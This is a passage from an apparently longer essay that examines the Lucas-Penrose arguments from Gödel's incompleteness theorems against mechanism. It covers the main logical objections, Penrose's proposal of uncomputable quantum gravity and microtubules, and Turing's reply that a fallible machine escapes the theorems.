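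The dilemma is valid, but Lucas can learn that G is true only if the mechanist answers correctly, and an honest mechanist may not know the answer. Lucas thinks a mechanist who doesn't know should find out. In his 1990 retrospect, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, he adds that people can sometimes establish consistency, as Gentzen did for Peano Arithmetic. He is right, and he does beat a machine that proves only the theorems of Peano Arithmetic, but nobody proposes that machine as a model of a mathematician. Programs complicated enough to be plausible models are the ones whose consistency is hardest to establish.

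The contest is also uneven, because Lucas receives a hint that M does not. The American philosopher David Lewis took up this point in *Lucas Against Mechanism II* (1979), and Lucas's rejoinder of the same title (1984) sets out the distinction on which Lewis relied. What Lucas would ordinarily say may differ from what he would say when accused of being M, and the same is true of a machine. Comparing Lucas's output after an accusation with M's output before one is therefore unfair. If M may also use the premise that M is consistent, it derives G in one step. Lucas answered that, when accused of being M, he could see on that supposition that G was true. But because his conclusion rests on a supposition, Lucas still has only a conditional, as Putnam said.

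### A machine that does not know which machine it is

Benacerraf, in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), argues that Gödel's theorems leave open the possibility that Lucas is a consistent machine whose program is too complicated for him to discover. To construct G, Lucas needs the program in a form that he can read. Someone who can only watch the output of a sealed box may be unable to work out the program inside, and Lucas may be in this position with regard to himself.

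Benacerraf rebuilds the argument with all its premises showing. To reach a contradiction, Lucas has to suppose that there is a machine W for which three things hold:

- Lucas can prove that W contains basic arithmetic.
- Lucas can prove that everything W proves is something he can prove.
- W can prove everything Lucas can prove.

Lucas assumes that whatever he can prove is true. So if he can prove that W's theorems are all among his own, he can prove that W is consistent. W can prove everything he can, so it can prove its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, W is then inconsistent, and so is Lucas. At least one of the three suppositions must therefore be false. Lucas rejects the last, but either of the others could just as well be false. Benacerraf concludes that if he is a Turing machine, his nature prevents him from obeying the injunction "know thyself".

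In *Satan stultified* Lucas complains that this version of mechanism is empty. Its defenders tell him that he is a machine, and when he asks which one, they answer that he is himself. But a claim that something exists can have content even if nobody can identify the thing. Biologists knew that each person had a genome long before anyone had sequenced one. The existence argument in the previous section is meant to support mechanism with general evidence of this kind, without identifying a program.

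Lucas's other complaint is that Benacerraf's position is ω-inconsistent, because on that position some machine is equivalent to Lucas, yet for each particular machine there is an argument that it isn't. But the complaint assumes that Lucas has such an argument for every machine, which is the point in dispute. If Lucas is a consistent machine, he has no such argument about the machine he is, because he cannot establish that it is consistent.

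Krajewski imagines that people build robots, which then evolve on the Moon for many generations until one of them, Luke, has exactly Lucas's mathematical ability. Luke's program is too intricate for anyone to understand, so nobody can tell that the two are equal. Luke might well be tempted to prove himself superior by producing Lucas's Gödel sentence, and he would have as much right to try as Lucas.

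### How much Lucas has to verify

Lewis's earlier paper, *Lucas against Mechanism* (1969), is more sympathetic to Lucas than most of the criticism. Lewis reads him as rightly defending a rule of inference with infinitely many premises. Roughly, the rule says that if all the theorems of a system are true, one may conclude that the system is consistent. Adding this rule to Peano Arithmetic gives what Lewis calls Lucas arithmetic. Its theorems are all true, and no machine can produce the whole of it, so anyone who could would not be a machine. But Lewis sees no reason to think Lucas can tell, in general, which sentences belong to it, because an application of the rule may depend on infinitely many theorems, and a person cannot check them one by one.

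The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* quotes Lucas's reply that he has to produce "only a small, relevant part" of Lucas arithmetic. One sentence is enough to win one round, but which sentence is relevant depends on the machine. To win every round, as Lucas claims he would, he must be able to verify the right sentence for any consistent machine, and he has given no reason to believe that he could.

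### Counting past infinity

The British statistician I. J. Good called Lucas's victory hollow because Gödel's construction is mechanical. A second computer could carry it out and "put the human operator out of a job", as Good wrote in *Human and Machine Logic* (1967). Lucas can reply, as before, that the second computer has a Gödel sentence too. Good is mainly interested in what happens as this exchange continues.

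Adding the Gödel sentence of the original system, F₀, gives F₁, adding the Gödel sentence of F₁ gives F₂, and so on. A single program can generate all of these, which gives a system called F_ω, where ω is the first transfinite ordinal, the first number after all the finite ones. F_ω has its own Gödel sentence, and adding it gives F_ω+1. The sequence continues to F_ω+ω, F_ω×ω and much larger systems. Good explains this with a hierarchy of gods, in which one Zeus made all the finitely numbered gods and another Zeus made him.

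To build a system far up this series, one needs a way to name its position. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene proved that no program can name all the ordinals needed. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that people would eventually run out of names too. Good believed, but didn't prove, that a well-written program could count as far as any person ever will.

Lucas answers in his retrospect that this is the mechanist's problem, because the mechanist has to devise ever larger systems while the mind "needs only to go on to the next one". Writing down the next sentence is easy, but knowing that it is true requires knowing that the system below it is consistent. High in the series, this can depend on whether some complicated notation really names an ordinal. So each time the mechanist makes a difficult move, Lucas also has to do difficult work before he can safely respond. Nobody knows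 how far people can go in this. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro, whom Krajewski quotes, concluded that the series supports neither mechanism nor its opponents.

### A sentence that Lucas cannot assert

C. H. Whiteley's *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a short reply to Lucas, uses the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it and remains consistent, he makes it false. If he can't assert it consistently, it is true, and everyone else can say so. Whiteley doubted that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle the matter, though he did not defend mechanism. A very simple machine could print his sentence, but that would not show that it had a better mind than Lucas, or a different kind of mind, and it is hard to see why Lucas's ability to assert G should show more about him.

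Lucas could say that the two sentences are not alike, since Whiteley's refers directly to itself, while G is a statement about whole numbers.

The difference is real, but Benacerraf found a related difficulty without any such trick. In an appendix, he combines the principle "whatever I can prove is true" with a sentence, built by Gödel's coding, that amounts to "I cannot prove this sentence". If he could prove it, it would be true, so he could not prove it. Therefore he cannot prove it. But in reasoning this way he has proved the sentence, so he contradicts himself without having assumed anything about machines. The contradiction comes from assuming both that his proofs are always right and that "what I can prove" is definite enough to code in arithmetic. Lucas's argument needs something very like the first assumption.

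### Experts who trusted inconsistent systems

Lucas admits that people contradict themselves, but calls these lapses "mistakes rather than set policies". People who notice that two of their beliefs conflict give one of them up. They are also selective about what they will say, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove any statement. But this applies to contradictions that people have noticed. An unnoticed one does no visible harm, and even careful logicians have relied on systems that contained one.

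Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms that he took to be laws of logic. One of them implied that for every condition there is a collection of all the things that meet it. In 1902, while the second volume of this work was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves. That collection is a member of itself if and only if it isn't.

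Other logicians besides Frege also published systems that proved inconsistent. Church published a system of logic in 1932 and revised it the next year because it had turned out to be inconsistent. In 1935 his former students Kleene and Rosser showed that the revised system was inconsistent too. Rosser later derived a contradiction from the system in Quine's 1940 textbook *Mathematical Logic*, and Hao Wang repaired that system.

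Suppose Lucas had played his game in 1900 against a machine that listed the theorems of Frege's system. Frege had every reason to vouch for the system's consistency, so Lucas would have accepted his word and asserted its Gödel sentence. That sentence would have been false, because Frege's system was inconsistent and an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence. A long but elementary calculation would confirm that the proof exists, so Lucas would have contradicted ordinary arithmetic.

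Lucas draws a different lesson from the collapse of early set theory. Mathematicians replaced the faulty system, and would do the same again. He describes consistency as partly a decision, since people can resolve to remove any contradiction they find, and says that believing in one's own consistency is ultimately "an act of faith". He also thinks that nobody can reason at all without assuming it. But resolving to repair contradictions doesn't guarantee that there are none now, and an assumption can be indispensable and still false. In *Satan stultified* he suggests that a rational person's output is a series of formal systems, each correcting the last. This describes what happened after Frege well, but it would also describe a machine that revises its axioms, and the original argument does not straightforwardly apply to such a machine.

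These cases count against the claim that everything a person is prepared to assert in mathematics is consistent, and that the person knows this. They give no reason to doubt the much weaker claim that Peano Arithmetic, which mathematicians have used for well over a century, is consistent.

### Krajewski's theorem

Krajewski gives an objection that does not depend on whether Lucas is in fact consistent. Think of Lucas's strategy as a method that takes the program of a machine and returns a sentence, and assume the following:

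1. The method is a definite procedure, which a program could carry out.
2. It returns a sentence for every consistent machine. It may or may not return one for inconsistent machines.
3. When the machine is consistent, the sentence is one that the machine does not prove.

The sentence need not be a Gödel sentence or even be true. Krajewski proves that the answers such a method gives, taken together, are inconsistent.

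To prove this, suppose the answers are consistent with one another. Because the method is mechanical, some machine K lists all the answers and nothing else. K is then a consistent machine, so the method has an answer to K, and this must be a sentence that K does not list. But K lists every answer the method gives. This is a contradiction, so the answers cannot all be consistent.

Lucas might reply that he would answer only when the machine is consistent. But no program can pick out exactly the consistent machines. If one could, another program could collect their Gödel sentences and use them as axioms. These sentences are all true, so the resulting system would be consistent, and its own Gödel sentence would be among its axioms, which Gödel's theorem rules out. To answer all the consistent machines and no others, Lucas would therefore need an ability that no machine has. He may have such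 an ability, but he can't assume so in an argument meant to prove it. His retrospect raises the same problem by appealing to an intuitive "style of arguing" that he says a mind can grasp although nobody can fully specify it. If a program could carry out this style of arguing, the theorem would apply to it, and otherwise Lucas has assumed that minds can do what programs cannot.

Some people, including Penrose in his later version of the argument, promise to answer only sound machines. The same proof, with "sound" in place of "consistent", shows that at least one of their answers is false. So a method for beating every machine leads to inconsistency or unsoundness if it is mechanical, and the argument is circular if it isn't.

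Lucas could decline to answer whenever he was unsure about a machine. That would be sensible and might keep him consistent, but he would lose those rounds and could no longer claim to beat every machine. Krajewski's theorem does not prove mechanism either. If people have abilities beyond those of any machine, they could answer every consistent machine correctly, but they would need some other way to show that they have those abilities.

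### How logicians judge the argument

According to Krajewski, the dominant view among mathematical logicians is that Lucas's argument is wrong. Lucas took some comfort from his critics, because each rejected a different step and accepted the steps others rejected. Some say that people may be consistent machines without knowing it, and others that people may be inconsistent machines. Krajewski replies that the two objections complement each other, since people are either consistent or not, and the argument fails in both cases.

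Many who reject Lucas's argument do not believe in mechanism either. Gödel was convinced that the mind is not a machine, but thought that his theorem alone could not prove this. The theorem does show that if a person is equivalent to some consistent machine, that person cannot prove the arithmetical statement that the machine is consistent.

The American logician Emil Post went through the whole argument in a paper written in 1941, twenty years before Lucas published it. Post observed that once someone has built a machine to do logic, people can prove a theorem that the machine does not prove. On further thought, he added, "The conclusion that man is not a machine is invalid."

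## Penrose's argument and his appeal to uncomputable physics

Roger Penrose extended Lucas's argument to physics. Brains are physical objects, so if they can do something that no computer can do, some physical process in them must be impossible to compute. Penrose concluded that physics is missing a fundamental law, and that this law is uncomputable, meaning no Turing machine can work out its consequences.

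Penrose made the case in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and defended the second book against nine critics in the journal *Psyche*. In that reply, Penrose (1996) recalls that his view was once close to what people now call strong AI. He changed his mind as a graduate student in Cambridge in 1952–53, when he sat in on a logic course and learned what Gödel had proved.

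### A procedure that mathematicians could trust

*Shadows of the Mind* contains two arguments from Gödel's theorem. The first is close to Lucas's, but its conclusion is more careful. Suppose that mathematicians establish truths by following a procedure that a computer could carry out, and that they know this procedure is sound. Then they also know that its Gödel sentence is true. The procedure cannot establish this, so it is not their whole method. Penrose concludes that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm".

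None of the nine critics disputed this conclusion. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) accepts it in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* and adds that it is no threat to AI. Even if the conclusion is true, people could be following an unsound procedure, or a sound one that they cannot recognise as sound, and Penrose needs to exclude both possibilities.

Mathematicians make mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, one of the nine critics. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the flaw until 1890. Penrose replies that such errors are correctable. His argument concerns what people could prove in principle, and he thinks that if mathematical reasoning were unsound even in principle, most of science would collapse.

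This reply protects the argument but makes it less relevant to AI. Penrose allows that it may seem reasonable to think of actual mathematicians as computational, even if the ideal they strive for is not. He then asks how a computer could get closer and closer to an ideal beyond computation. But the relabelling program described earlier does this, since it approaches a complete set of correct labels that no program could list. Human-level AI would also only have to match actual mathematicians, not ideal ones.

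Penrose argues against the possibility that people use a sound procedure they cannot recognise as sound. Such a procedure, he says, would consist of axioms and rules. People would see that the axioms were true, and they would hardly rely on rules that they found "fundamentally dubious". Chalmers objects that a program need not consist of axioms and rules. A simulation of a whole brain might take in a statement, process it and eventually answer "yes". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the brain itself, and nobody could tell by inspecting them that they never lead from true statements to false ones.

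A brain scan would not help Penrose's argument either. People who learned from a scan which program they were would be using information from outside that program, and Gödel's theorem does not rule out a system learning from an outside source that it is consistent.

Penrose also doubts that such a procedure could have evolved. It would have to deal with questions that the standard axioms of set theory leave open, and our ancestors' survival never depended on answering them. He thinks natural selection favoured a general ability to understand, and that this ability is not computational. But a mechanist can also say that selection favoured a general ability, such as learning from examples and checking one's own reasoning. Penrose's point about evolution gives no reason to think a general ability can't be computational.

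People might also build the procedure deliberately. Penrose imagines robots that learn mathematics through neural networks, simulated evolution and random inputs, and whose finished programs nobody understands. He argues that their makers would still know the mechanisms that produced the programs, and could in principle use those mechanisms to construct a formal system that proves everything the robots regard as beyond doubt. Present-day AI is similar, in that engineers know how they trained a network but don't understand the result. But someone could compute what the robots will assert without knowing whether it is true. The robots reach a contradiction only if they are also certain of their own soundness.

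The logician Solomon Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but says that Penrose's argument does nothing to strengthen this belief. He objects that the argument treats mathematicians as programs that list theorems by generating every proof in turn, whereas mathematicians find proofs through trial and error, insight and inspiration, and check them afterwards. This description of mathematicians is fair, but it does not count against mechanism. Gödel's theorem concerns which statements a program can prove, however it finds the proofs, and a program that uses heuristics also has a formal system corresponding to its output.

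### "I am F"

Penrose calls the second argument the central new one in the book and complains that almost everyone missed it. He presents it mainly through a dialogue in which a robot mathematician learns how its makers built it, decides that its program can only have come from God, and goes mad.

Let F be any formal system. "I am F" is shorthand for the claim that F proves exactly what people can in principle prove by methods they accept as beyond doubt. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. An idealised mathematician can then reason as follows.

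1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Whatever I can prove is true. So everything F proves is true, and F is sound.
3. "I am F" is also true, by supposition. Adding a true axiom to a sound system gives a sound system, so F′ is sound.
4. F′ is therefore consistent. So its Gödel sentence, G(F′), is true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. I have just derived G(F′) from the supposition that I am F. So I have proved, without supposing anything, that *if I am F, then G(F′)*.
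6. If I am F, then F proves whatever I can prove. So F proves "if I am F, then G(F′)".
7. F′ contains F and also has the axiom "I am F". So F′ proves G(F′).
8. This contradicts step 4, so I am not F. Since F could have been any formal system, no formal system captures what I can prove.

Penrose's argument avoids the main objection to Lucas, who had to find out whether a given machine was consistent. Penrose's mathematician never examines F, because its soundness follows from the supposition that F is the mathematician. Putnam had objected that Lucas knows only a conditional, which F can prove too. Penrose needs only a conditional, and F's ability to prove it leads to the contradiction in his argument.

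Chalmers presents a version in which the mathematician *knows* "I am F", where F is a formal system, and concludes that people could never discover which formal system they were. Penrose replies that his argument only supposes "I am F", so it supports the stronger conclusion that people cannot be any such system, even one they never discover.

Chalmers thinks the argument avoids the obvious flaws of earlier ones, but says it seems to reach its conclusion "as if by magic". F could presumably go through the same eight steps and prove that it is not F. If F is a possible system, something must be wrong with the reasoning. Chalmers traces the error to step 2.

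### The same contradiction without a machine

Using a suggestion from Daryl McCullough, another of the nine critics, Chalmers shows that certainty about one's own consistency leads to a contradiction even if one is not a machine. Write B(A) for "I believe A beyond doubt". The reasoner can do basic arithmetic and also meets four conditions:

1. If the reasoner can assert A, the reasoner can assert B(A).
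2. The reasoner can assert that if B(A) and B(A → C), then B(C).
3. The reasoner can assert that if B(A), then B(B(A)).
4. The reasoner can assert that B(0 = 1) is false. In other words, the reasoner is certain of being consistent.

Gödel's method yields a sentence S for which the reasoner can prove

S ↔ not B(S)

The reasoner now argues: "Suppose I believe S. Then by condition 3, I believe that I believe S. But S implies that I don't believe S, so I also believe that I don't believe S. My beliefs therefore contradict each other, and I believe 0 = 1. But by condition 4, I don't believe 0 = 1. So I don't believe S, which means S is true."

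The reasoner has asserted S and so can assert B(S) by condition 1. But by the first half of the argument, B(S) leads to B(0 = 1), which the reasoner has ruled out. This is the proof of the second incompleteness theorem with "believe" in place of "prove", and no step assumes that a program could list the reasoner's beliefs.

Dropping any one of the four conditions avoids the contradiction. Chalmers drops the fourth and concludes that people may be sound but cannot know it beyond doubt. Penrose blames the contradiction in step 8 on the supposition that a formal system captures human reasoning, but a similar contradiction arises without that supposition, which is a problem for his case whichever condition is at fault.

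Penrose finds it odd to say that mathematicians can't trust their own methods of proof, since the point of a proof is to produce belief. He also gives an example of a reasoner that can safely trust itself. A P-sentence is a statement that a particular computation never halts, and the reasoner asserts all the true P-sentences and nothing else. It may privately reflect that everything it asserts is true. No contradiction follows, because Chalmers's sentence S is not a P-sentence and the reasoner is not allowed to assert it. Penrose says that his argument escapes the objection because it needs soundness only for P-sentences.

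The example works, but the same restriction breaks the eight-step argument in two places. One is step 3, where the mathematician adds a true axiom to F and infers that the result is sound. This inference can fail if F is sound only for P-sentences. Feferman provides a suitable example while correcting a different claim in the book. His example is "self-hating" Peano Arithmetic, which is Peano Arithmetic with its own inconsistency added as an axiom. This system is consistent, and Feferman points out that any consistent system containing Peano Arithmetic is sound for P-sentences. But adding the true statement that the self-hating system is consistent makes it inconsistent, because that statement implies that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which contradicts the false axiom.

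The other gap is at step 6, where F has to prove "if I am F, then G(F′)". That is not a P-sentence, because it is partly about what people can prove. If F has to match people only on P-sentences, it need not prove this sentence. Stern finds in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* that both inferences also fail when the argument is restricted to statements of arithmetic, and sees no other restriction that would make the argument work.

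Feferman's review also lists technical errors in the book's account of Gödel's theorems. The most important concerns ω-consistency, an assumption stronger than consistency that Gödel used in 1931. Penrose had thought that Gödel's sentence was equivalent to the ω-consistency of F, but it only follows from it. He accepted the corrections. Both men thought that the argument's success depended on other points. Feferman's review does not discuss the second argument.

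### Koellner's test

Stern writes out Penrose's reasoning in symbols and finds that it relies on two principles about what people can prove:

- If people can prove a statement, it is true.
- From a proof of a statement, one may infer that people can prove it.

Both assumptions look harmless, but John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the 1960s that together they lead to a contradiction in any theory with basic arithmetic. Benacerraf had met the same difficulty when examining Lucas's argument. Shapiro reaches a similar conclusion about truth in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*. Penrose's argument seems to use the word "true" without restriction, and if so, its premises are inconsistent.

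One could try to repair the premises. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) limits the question of mechanism to an idealised human mind, free of ordinary limitations and defects. Its sequel, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tests Penrose's new argument in DTK, a formal theory with one predicate for truth and another for what the idealised mind can prove. Both predicates can apply to sentences that contain them, as they must if the idealised mind is to reason about reasoning.

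Koellner shows that Penrose's argument is invalid in the theory DTK. DTK proves that the mind surpasses every machine, or some mathematical questions are beyond all human proof, or both, but it can't prove or refute either claim individually. Adding stronger principles about human provability doesn't change these results, and Koellner gives reasons to expect the same results from other plausible theories of truth.

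Later work on DTK supports a weaker conclusion than Penrose wanted. According to *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022), people know at least one truth that the formal system cannot derive, but this truth lies outside arithmetic. *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (2024) concludes that, under certain conditions, what a formal system proves must differ from what people can know. But the system might prove more mathematics than people can know, rather than less, in which case people could never settle whether it was consistent.

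Stern did find some theories of truth in which a different argument against mechanism succeeds. The argument uses the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". In these theories neither the liar sentence nor its negation is true, so "the liar sentence or its negation" is not true either. An idealised mind that asserts only truths will not assert it. But every machine that uses ordinary logic proves all statements of the form "A or not A", so no such machine matches the mind. Stern is unconvinced, because the argument exploits a peculiarity of these theories and a machine with a weaker logic could also leave "the liar sentence or its negation" unproved.

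The computer scientists Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford made a more general objection in *Why Gödel's theorem cannot refute computationalism* (1998). They argue that Penrose switches between precise and imprecise senses of his key terms. Gödel's method requires an exact definition of what a system proves, but "what mathematicians can see to be true" is an everyday notion. Treating it as exact turns plausible claims about people into paradoxes.

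Penrose says that the simple version of the argument, which persuaded him as a student, has always been good enough for him, and he does not rest his case on the second. He regards an unknowable or unsound procedure as logically possible but implausible, and asks why anyone should be attached to computationalism. That is a reasonable question, but his case then depends on a judgement of plausibility rather than a proof.

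### A law that no computer could follow

The known laws of physics appear to be computable to any accuracy that an experiment could check, though mathematicians have found odd exceptions. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the wave equation can turn a computable starting state into an uncomputable one, but only if the starting state is less smooth than physicists expect a real wave to be.

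Penrose needs a process that is neither computable nor merely random. Ordinary quantum mechanics does not provide one, because a conventional computer can simulate any quantum computer, though perhaps very slowly. Randomness is not enough either, because a computer with a source of random numbers could reproduce the statistics of a random brain process.

He looks for it in the least settled part of quantum theory. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, such as being in two places. The theory's basic equation describes how superpositions develop and never selects one of the states, yet a measurement always finds just one. Physicists therefore use a second rule, called collapse, and they disagree about what it represents. Penrose thinks that collapse is a real event and that gravity is responsible for it. An object in two places at once would curve space and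 time in two different ways, and he proposes that such a superposition is unstable and lasts for about

τ ≈ ħ/E

where E is a gravitational energy that measures how far apart the two arrangements of mass are. By this formula, an electron could stay in two places for an extremely long time, but a cat could not.

The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi had published a very similar model in 1989, in which the surviving state is random. Penrose suggests that an uncomputable law determines it instead. When one critic took him to mean that the timing of the collapse was uncomputable, Penrose explained that he meant which state survives. He calls his reasons for expecting uncomputability "far from conclusive", and the theory that would contain the law does not yet exist.

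This law would have to go beyond even Turing's oracle machines, which have an extra component, the oracle, that answers any question about whether an ordinary machine halts. Gödel's method applies to these machines too, since none of them can solve the halting problem for machines of its own kind. It also applies to machines with a stronger oracle, and so on up a very long series. Penrose accepts that if his arguments are right, human understanding must differ from everything in this series, which to him makes understanding very mysterious. This consequence is also a reason to doubt the arguments, because they would seem to exclude nearly every exact description of human mathematical ability, including non-mechanical ones.

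In *Between The Motion And The Act*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin (1995) sets aside whether the Gödelian argument is sound and attacks the step from it to physics. He argues that a person says and writes only a finite amount in a lifetime, and some program can produce any given finite output, so nothing a person does could show that physics is uncomputable. Penrose replies that astronomers also have only finitely many observations of the planets, which a program could print, yet people can still infer a law of gravity from them. He adds that a program that stored answers to every possible conversation would be impossibly large, and its author would already need to know the right answers.

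Penrose is right that finite evidence can support a physical theory. It does so when the theory explains the evidence better than its rivals do. But there is no uncomputable theory to compare with rivals, so the only support for uncomputable physics in the brain comes from the Gödelian arguments and Penrose's general dissatisfaction with quantum theory.

### Quantum states in a warm brain

Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist in Arizona, proposed that this might happen in the brain's microtubules, which Hameroff had earlier suggested process information. Microtubules are tiny tubes inside cells, made of a protein called tubulin, that serve as scaffolding and as tracks for transport. In the theory, known as Orch OR (short for "orchestrated objective reduction"), tubulin molecules enter a superposition of different shapes. Once the superposition involves enough mass, it collapses,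 and the resulting shapes alter the connections among thousands of neurons at once.

Other cells have microtubules too, and people have asked Penrose why the liver isn't conscious. He answers that microtubules in neurons lie parallel and are mostly stable, while in most other cells they spread out from a centre and keep growing and shrinking. Critics have also pointed to colchicine, a gout drug that breaks microtubules down without making patients unconscious. Penrose replies that little of the drug reaches the brain, and that most microtubules there resist it.

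Keeping the superposition going for long enough is a harder problem. Contact with surrounding molecules destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence, and such contact is frequent in the warm, wet brain. In *Importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, and a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. The brain processes that accompany thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Hameroff and Penrose's 1996 model linked collapse to brain rhythms of about 40 cycles per second, which requires superpositions that last about 25 milliseconds. Tegmark's estimate for microtubules is more than a hundred billion times too short.

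Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in *Quantum computation in brain microtubules* (2002) that Tegmark had analysed a different model. For example, he had assumed that the two superposed states were much further apart than Orch OR requires. With their own assumptions, Tegmark's formula gave superpositions lasting between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is much longer than his estimate but still at least 250 times shorter than the required 25 milliseconds. They also argued that his formula does not apply to their model, since it implies that superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, and that ordered water and a supply of energy could protect the microtubules further. Nobody had shown that these protections exist in living neurons, so the reply made the theory harder to rule out but gave no direct evidence for it.

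Even a long-lasting superposition would have to spread from neuron to neuron, and Penrose admitted in 1996 that getting it across the gaps between them was "a fundamental problem". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist Stanley Klein also objected that Penrose never says what quantum effects could do to the connections between neurons that ordinary chemistry could not.

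Experiments since then have tested parts of the proposal. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported signs of superradiance, a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light together, in microtubules at room temperature. The proposal does require quantum effects in microtubules, but when other researchers predicted superradiance there in the 1990s, Penrose wrote that it might not be enough, because he needs superpositions that last until gravity ends them.

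Also in 2024, Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and found that the rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This suggests that microtubules have some role in anaesthesia, but ordinary chemistry could explain that role.

Other physicists have looked for gravitational collapse itself. The simplest version of Diósi and Penrose's model implies that collapsing particles emit faint radiation. A team that included Diósi searched for this radiation deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy and reported in 2021 that there was too little of it for that version to be true. More complicated versions remain possible, and so do any that predict no radiation. None of these experiments tested for an uncomputable choice, and it is hard to see how one could without a theory that specifies the choice.

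### Ability and consciousness

Penrose makes one claim about what machines can do and another about whether they can be conscious. Chalmers separates the issues by asking what it takes to simulate human behaviour, to produce consciousness, and to explain consciousness. A person can consistently think that computation is enough to simulate human behaviour but not to produce consciousness. On that view, a computer might do all of a mathematician's work with no inner experience.

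Penrose rejects that combination. He holds that even simulating a conscious person's behaviour would require uncomputable physics, because he thinks that genuine understanding depends on consciousness and affects what people do. He says that he has been able to argue for uncomputability only in the case of understanding. His belief that other aspects of consciousness also require it is a further conjecture. Chalmers adds that such physics would leave consciousness as puzzling as before, since why quantum collapse in a microtubule should give rise to experience is no easier to see than why a computation should.

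Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, classify the objection that consciousness requires an uncomputable ability separately from the objection that it depends on quantum properties. They group the first with objections about which inputs lead to which outputs, and the second with objections about physical material. Orch OR combines both ideas, but evidence for one would not be evidence for the other. If experiments showed that consciousness depends on quantum states in microtubules, digital computers might never be conscious, but they could still equal people at mathematics and everything else.

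Only the claim about ability could limit human-level AI as defined here, and it can be tested. Penrose predicted that a computer without understanding would usually reveal that lack if the questions were probing enough. As evidence he cited a set of chess problems by William Hartston and David Norwood, some designed to be easy for people and hard for computers, and others the reverse. The results separated the people from the machines almost completely. But failures by chess programs of the early 1990s could not show that every later program would fail too.

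## Turing and Gödel on what the theorems leave open

Penrose took the failures of chess programs as a sign that they understood nothing. Turing had argued decades earlier that a machine must be free to make mistakes to be intelligent, and that the theorems have little bearing on a fallible machine. Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine, but claimed to have proved only a weaker conclusion.

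### Fair play for machines

Near the end of his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* (1947), about a computer he was designing, Turing considers an argument that an intelligent machine is a contradiction in terms. For some logical systems, no machine can separate the provable formulas from the unprovable ones with certainty, so a machine built to do this must give no answer for some formulas. A mathematician given such a formula would look for new methods of proof and so, the argument goes, ought to reach a decision eventually.

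Turing asked for "fair play". One could let the machine give an occasional wrong answer where it would otherwise give none. Mathematicians also blunder when they try out new techniques, but people tend to overlook this and give them another chance. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He thought that several theorems came close to proving this, but that they set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that makes no claim to infallibility. (Computer scientists have since proved a more exact result of this kind, about AI systems that people trust never to be wrong.)

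His report *Intelligent Machinery*, written the next year, gives an example. The story goes that a teacher told the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, later a great mathematician, to add 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54, and he wrote down 483 at once because he had noticed that the numbers rise in equal steps. Turing imagines giving him several sums like this, followed by 23 + 34 + 45 + … + 199 with one number changed from 111 to 112. Gauss might use his shortcut again and answer 1,887. The right answer is 1,888, and a less intelligent child who added the numbers one by one would probably have found it.

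Turing argued that fair play for machines also applied to their education. Mathematicians train for years, and even then, he said, nobody adds very much to the body of knowledge. So it would be unreasonable to expect a machine to work everything out without contact with people.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He also answers "the mathematical objection" there. The interrogator could describe a computer and ask whether it will ever answer "yes" to any question. If the computer described bears a certain relation to the machine being questioned, the machine being questioned will answer wrongly or never answer. Turing replies that nobody has proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He admits that people feel superior when they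 catch the machine out, but thinks they give wrong answers too often themselves to be very pleased.

Turing distinguishes two kinds of machine error. An "error of functioning" is a fault that makes a machine depart from its design, and an abstract Turing machine cannot have one. An "error of conclusion" is a false statement in the output, and a machine that follows its program exactly can still produce any number of these. For example, it could type "0 = 1" repeatedly. A more useful machine might draw general conclusions from limited evidence, but any method of doing that will sometimes lead to a false one.

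Lucas would not allow the machine this freedom. He considered a machine that makes some choices at random, but required that it choose only among steps that could not lead to an inconsistency. Suppose the choice is whether to adopt a statement A as a new axiom of a consistent system F that contains basic arithmetic. Adding A makes F inconsistent exactly when F proves not-A, and no program can determine, for every A, whether F proves not-A. So a machine can be guaranteed to obey Lucas's rule only if it rejects some statements it could safely have added. Frege and Church published inconsistent systems, so they did not work under such a rule.

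A machine that is allowed to make mistakes still can't solve the halting problem, because a solution has to be right every time. Turing replies that intelligence doesn't require solving it. His reply leaves open whether people have some other ability that machines lack, but anyone who thinks they do needs evidence from outside the theorems.

### A fixed program with changing opinions

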